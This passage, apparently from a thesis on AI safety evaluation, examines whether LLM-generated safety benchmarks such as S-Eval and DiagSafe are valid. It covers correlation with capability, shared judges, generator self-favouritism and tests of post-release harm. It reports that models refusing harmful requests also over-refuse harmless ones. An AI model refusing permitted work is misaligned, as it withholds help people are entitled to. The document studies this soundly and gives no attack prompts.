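The ethics benchmarks thus behave much like another test of ability. Rankings on bias, privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks also followed capability more closely than one another, and the correlation with capability was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Two of the three unsafe-behaviour benchmarks consist of questions written by a language model. The third tests hazardous knowledge, which more capable models naturally have more of. The study doesn't compare generated benchmarks with human-written ones as groups, so it can't show whether generation makes this problem worse.

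Refusal and over-refusal tests are designed to measure different things, but models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Agreement between a generated benchmark and an established refusal benchmark is therefore weaker evidence of validity than it seems, because the two would also agree if both measured general caution. A developer can check for this by including an over-refusal test in the comparison.

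Benchmarks can also correlate because they share a scoring method. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal to test whether measuring the same property or using the same format better predicted the correlation between two benchmarks. With three formats, the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for the property. When they classified format only by whether a benchmark used a language-model judge, it was 0.526 for format and −0.058 for the property. Those figures probably overstate the judge's effect, because all the benchmarks with a judge measured refusal and only one refusal benchmark, a multiple-choice test, lacked one. Reasoning and comprehension tests may also correlate because both require general ability, which the regression attributes to their similar formats. Still, the multiple-choice refusal test ranked models more like other multiple-choice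 tests than like the other refusal tests, so developers should compare their scores with at least one measure that uses a different method.

Two sound safety benchmarks could easily rank the same models differently if they emphasise different harms. Li and colleagues picked three models with overall unsafe rates between 18.6% and 20.9% on DiagSafe. On radiological and nuclear requests, their rates ranged from 11.6% to 26.0%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest rate of the three for suicide and self-harm and the lowest for chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. Weak agreement therefore doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad, and developers should match the harms before they interpret a low correlation.

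A developer can apply a simple test from the study to a new benchmark:

relabelling statistic = average |ρ| with tests of another property − average |ρ| with tests of its own

A positive value suggests that the benchmark has the wrong name. The value was 0.15 for the accuracy score of BBQ, a bias benchmark, when the other property was reasoning. It was between −0.62 and −0.52 for the over-refusal prompts of OR-Bench, so those scores fit their label. Desai and colleagues published every model's answers, so the developer only has to run some of the same models on the new prompts. Their data cover single-turn prompts in Latin script and are therefore of little use for long conversations or prompts in Chinese.

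### Allowing for model size

Tests can agree because they all depend on something else. Among children aged five to fifteen, the better readers are also the faster runners, because older children do better at both. For language models, size can play the part of age. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, proposes a statistical model that allows for this, the *structured capabilities model*. In outline, it has two parts:

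capability = effect of model size + differences that size doesn't explain

score = effect of capability + measurement error

One older approach, borrowed from psychology, infers capabilities from patterns in the scores but leaves out model size, so the main "capability" it finds is often just size. Another, based on how regularly models improve with scale, leaves out measurement error, so it counts the quirks of particular benchmarks as ability. Kearns fitted both models and the combined one to a large public collection of capability scores. The combined model matched the data better, allowing for complexity, than the psychological one, and predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the one based on scale. Kearns didn't test safety benchmarks, so the thesis's contribution here is the method.

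A safety developer can start with something simpler, the partial correlation, which estimates how far two benchmarks S and H agree among models of equal size or general ability G:

r(S,H given G) = (r(S,H) − r(S,G) r(H,G)) / √((1 − r(S,G)²)(1 − r(H,G)²))

Suppose scores on a generated and a human-written benchmark correlate at 0.8. If each correlates at 0.7 with general ability, adjusting for ability lowers the correlation between them to 0.61. If each correlates at 0.85 with ability, the adjustment lowers it to 0.28, and most of the agreement could come from ability. The adjustment can also remove too much. If greater skill with complicated tasks makes a model vulnerable to disguised requests, that skill is part of the explanation for its unsafe answers, so a developer should report the correlation with and without the adjustment.

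### S-Eval and four other benchmarks

Yuan and colleagues, who built S-Eval, compared 1,000 of its prompts in Chinese and 1,000 in English with four older benchmarks: AdvBench, the red-teaming prompts of HH-RLHF, Flames, and SafetyPrompts, a Chinese collection unrelated to the review of the same name by Röttger and colleagues. They translated the older prompts so that every benchmark existed in both languages, and used their own judge to score all the answers. The table gives the range of safety scores (the share of safe answers) for the 17 models tested in English, and rank correlations calculated from the published scores.

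| Benchmark | Lowest and highest score, English | Rank correlation with S-Eval, English | Rank correlation with S-Eval, Chinese (11 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 49.6% to 99.8% | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| HH-RLHF | 70.4% to 94.6% | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Flames | 67.4% to 92.4% | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| SafetyPrompts | 81.8% to 97.8% | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| S-Eval | 34.2% to 87.6% | | |

Yuan and colleagues emphasise that models scored lower on S-Eval than on the other benchmarks. The one exception is Llama-2-13B, which scored 85.1% on S-Eval and 84.6% on Flames. They also point out that the S-Eval scores are more spread out and more evenly distributed, and conclude that S-Eval reflects models' safety better.

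Lower scores don't support that conclusion, because S-Eval's filter removed the prompts that models answered most safely. If real users mostly make open requests, AdvBench's higher scores could be closer to what happens in deployment.

A wider spread of scores helps to rank models. Excluding outliers, Yuan and colleagues report a spread in English of 50.4 points for S-Eval and 7.5 for AdvBench. They call this a 95% confidence interval, but it measures differences between models, not uncertainty about any one score. That uncertainty is about ±3.0 points for a model scoring 60% on 1,000 S-Eval prompts and ±1.3 for a model scoring 97.5% on AdvBench's 520. Relative to this sampling error, S-Eval separates models about three times as well as AdvBench, although its raw spread is about seven times as wide.

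Models' scores can differ reliably for reasons other than safety. If a developer rewrote half of a benchmark's prompts in a language that only some of the models read well, the scores would spread further because of language skill. Part of the spread on S-Eval may also come from outside the models. ErnieBot-4.0 has the highest score, which Yuan and colleagues suggest may be due to a filter around the model that screens out sensitive words.

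The rank correlations are better evidence. People wrote the HH-RLHF prompts while trying to provoke harmful answers, so a correlation of 0.94 is a good sign that S-Eval's generated prompts capture something similar. It also means S-Eval can't be much better than HH-RLHF at ranking these models. Where two benchmarks disagree, as they do about Mistral-7B (last of 17 on S-Eval and eighth on SafetyPrompts), only a third measure could show which is right. Because the same judge scored every answer, its errors about a particular model could move that model up or down on all five benchmarks and so raise the correlations.

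### Generators and their own families

A generator might write prompts that its own family of models handles unusually well or badly. Testing this requires several generators and several target models, because a low unsafe rate for one family on one generator's prompts could just mean that the family is safe.

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested translation into English from languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language, and all three translated every text. The researchers ranked the translations from first to third and compared each model's average rank on the texts it wrote with its average rank on the texts the other two wrote.

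| Role of the generator | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | 0.12 places better | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Wrote the texts and judged the translations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

An independent program did the scoring for the first row, so the small advantage there came from writing the test. Judging added to the advantage, most of all for Claude. Xu and colleagues attribute part of the effect to repetitive writing. 22.3% of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrases many times, and Gemini translated such texts better than the other models did. Models write more varied text in languages they know well, so the advantage may be smaller for prompts in English or Chinese.

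In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), a different group from S-Eval's, tested seven models on questions about mathematics and language understanding, some written by the models and some by people. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of all the models. On average, this ratio was higher on a model's own questions than on human-written ones, by 0.103 for mathematics and 0.058 for language understanding. In separate experiments, they estimated the effects of three causes.

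| Cause | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The model repeats its own errors from the answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Topics suit the model | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Writing style suits the model | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The largest cause depends on an answer key, which safety prompts don't have. A similar problem could arise if a related model writes the scoring criteria or judges the answers. The other two causes could apply to safety directly, but they are small. Combining several generators and having them reword and correct one another's questions raised the average correlation with human-written benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833. Human-written benchmarks are an imperfect standard here too, because *Silencer* found signs that some models had seen those questions in training.

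A generator's questions can also put its own family at a disadvantage. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical safety in Japanese conversations, compared models' scores on questions from their own family and from others. The researchers subtracted each model's average and each question's average to control for differences in model safety and question difficulty. Claude models did significantly worse on questions from the Claude family, although they were the safest models overall. A benchmark could make its generator's family look less safe if the questions target that family's weaknesses, or if they are unusually demanding for models that reason like the generator. This result covers only one family on one benchmark, but it is a reason not to assume that every generator favors its own family.

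S-Eval allows a rough check for bias toward related models, because its generator and judge both started as Qwen-14B-Chat and three of the targets were Qwen models. In English, none of the three ranked clearly better on S-Eval than on the older benchmarks. In Chinese, the smallest ranked fifth of 11 on S-Eval and eighth or ninth on the others, while the other two kept roughly the same places. This is little evidence that the generator's prompts favour Qwen models. The comparison would not reveal bias in the judge, because the same judge scored every benchmark. Yuan and colleagues swapped generators in their experiment on crime prompts, but they report only the average over five targets, which can't show whether one of them had an advantage.

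DiagSafe has a similar overlap, since DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote its prompts and two of the 11 original targets, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, come from the same developer. Among the five newer models, the largest increase from DiagBase to DiagAttack was also in a DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The prompts may work especially well on DeepSeek models because a DeepSeek model wrote them, or these models may be weak against disguised requests from any source. The scores can't distinguish these explanations because only one model generated the prompts.

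To separate them, Li and colleagues could give the same intents, tasks and instructions to a second generator and test all the models on both sets. Suppose DeepSeek models have an unsafe rate of 45% on DeepSeek's prompts and 35% on the other generator's, while the remaining models have 35% and 30%. The family effect is then

(45 − 35) − (35 − 30) = 5 percentage points

Subtracting the second difference removes whatever makes DeepSeek's prompts harder for every model. The two generators' refusals and lost intents would have to be similar; otherwise, the comparison should use only intents that both converted successfully. The judge should belong to neither generator's model family.

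### Predicting harm after release

Agreement with other benchmarks can't show that a score predicts harm, because the benchmarks could all share the same artificial features. Li and colleagues validated DiagSafe against expert judgements of prompts and answers. Yuan and colleagues say that a company's use of S-Eval to assess models that serve millions of people demonstrates its effectiveness in practice. This shows that the company finds the tool useful, but testing whether the scores predict harm requires comparing them with later outcomes.

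The closest evidence comes from studies of how models behave in conversation. Sheahan and Carroll found that conversations generated by Petri ranked models much as ordinary WildChat conversations did. Williams and colleagues compared forecasts with misbehaviour after release, but their difficult prompts came from real users and predicted the direction of large changes no better than chance. Neither study tested whether the rate of unsafe answers to generated requests predicts incidents or harmful use. A harmful answer also may not lead to harm, since a restaurant owner who asks a model for reviews may never post them.

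To test directly whether the scores predict a model's behavior after release, researchers would finalize the generated prompts, the judge and the forecasts beforehand. After release, auditors would draw a random sample of conversations, find the requests for the harm in question and have people assess the answers by the judge's rules. They would record how often users make such requests separately from how often the model complies, because a benchmark could at best predict the compliance rate. Auditors could also compare the scores with reported incidents, but they would need to divide the counts by usage and search for abuse the same way for every model, because usage and search effort both affect the counts.

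Measuring rare harms requires a lot of data. If one message in 20,000 asks for fake reviews, an unsafe rate of 10% produces 5 harmful answers per million messages, and a rate of 20% produces 10. Auditors would need about 4.7 million messages from each model for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, even if they caught every harmful answer. They could read fewer by sampling suspicious conversations more heavily and using weights to correct for the oversampling. The number of models also limits the test. With ten releases, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to differ significantly from zero.

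The forecast should also beat simpler ones, such as assuming that the new model will behave like its predecessor or using a general ability score. Auditors could add data points by predicting each kind of harm separately, but they should then score how well they predicted the change in each harm between models, since some harms are more common than others in every model.

Decisions based on a benchmark score can hide how well it predicts harm. A company may hold back the models with the worst scores, leaving only models with similar scores to compare after release. It may also fix the failures that the benchmark found or add a filter, so the predicted harm doesn't happen. To limit this, an outside group could run a second set of prompts from the same generator and withhold the results until auditors have measured the outcome. The developer could still act on any serious danger revealed by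 the first set. The auditors would record any filter added before release, because the withheld score was measured without it.
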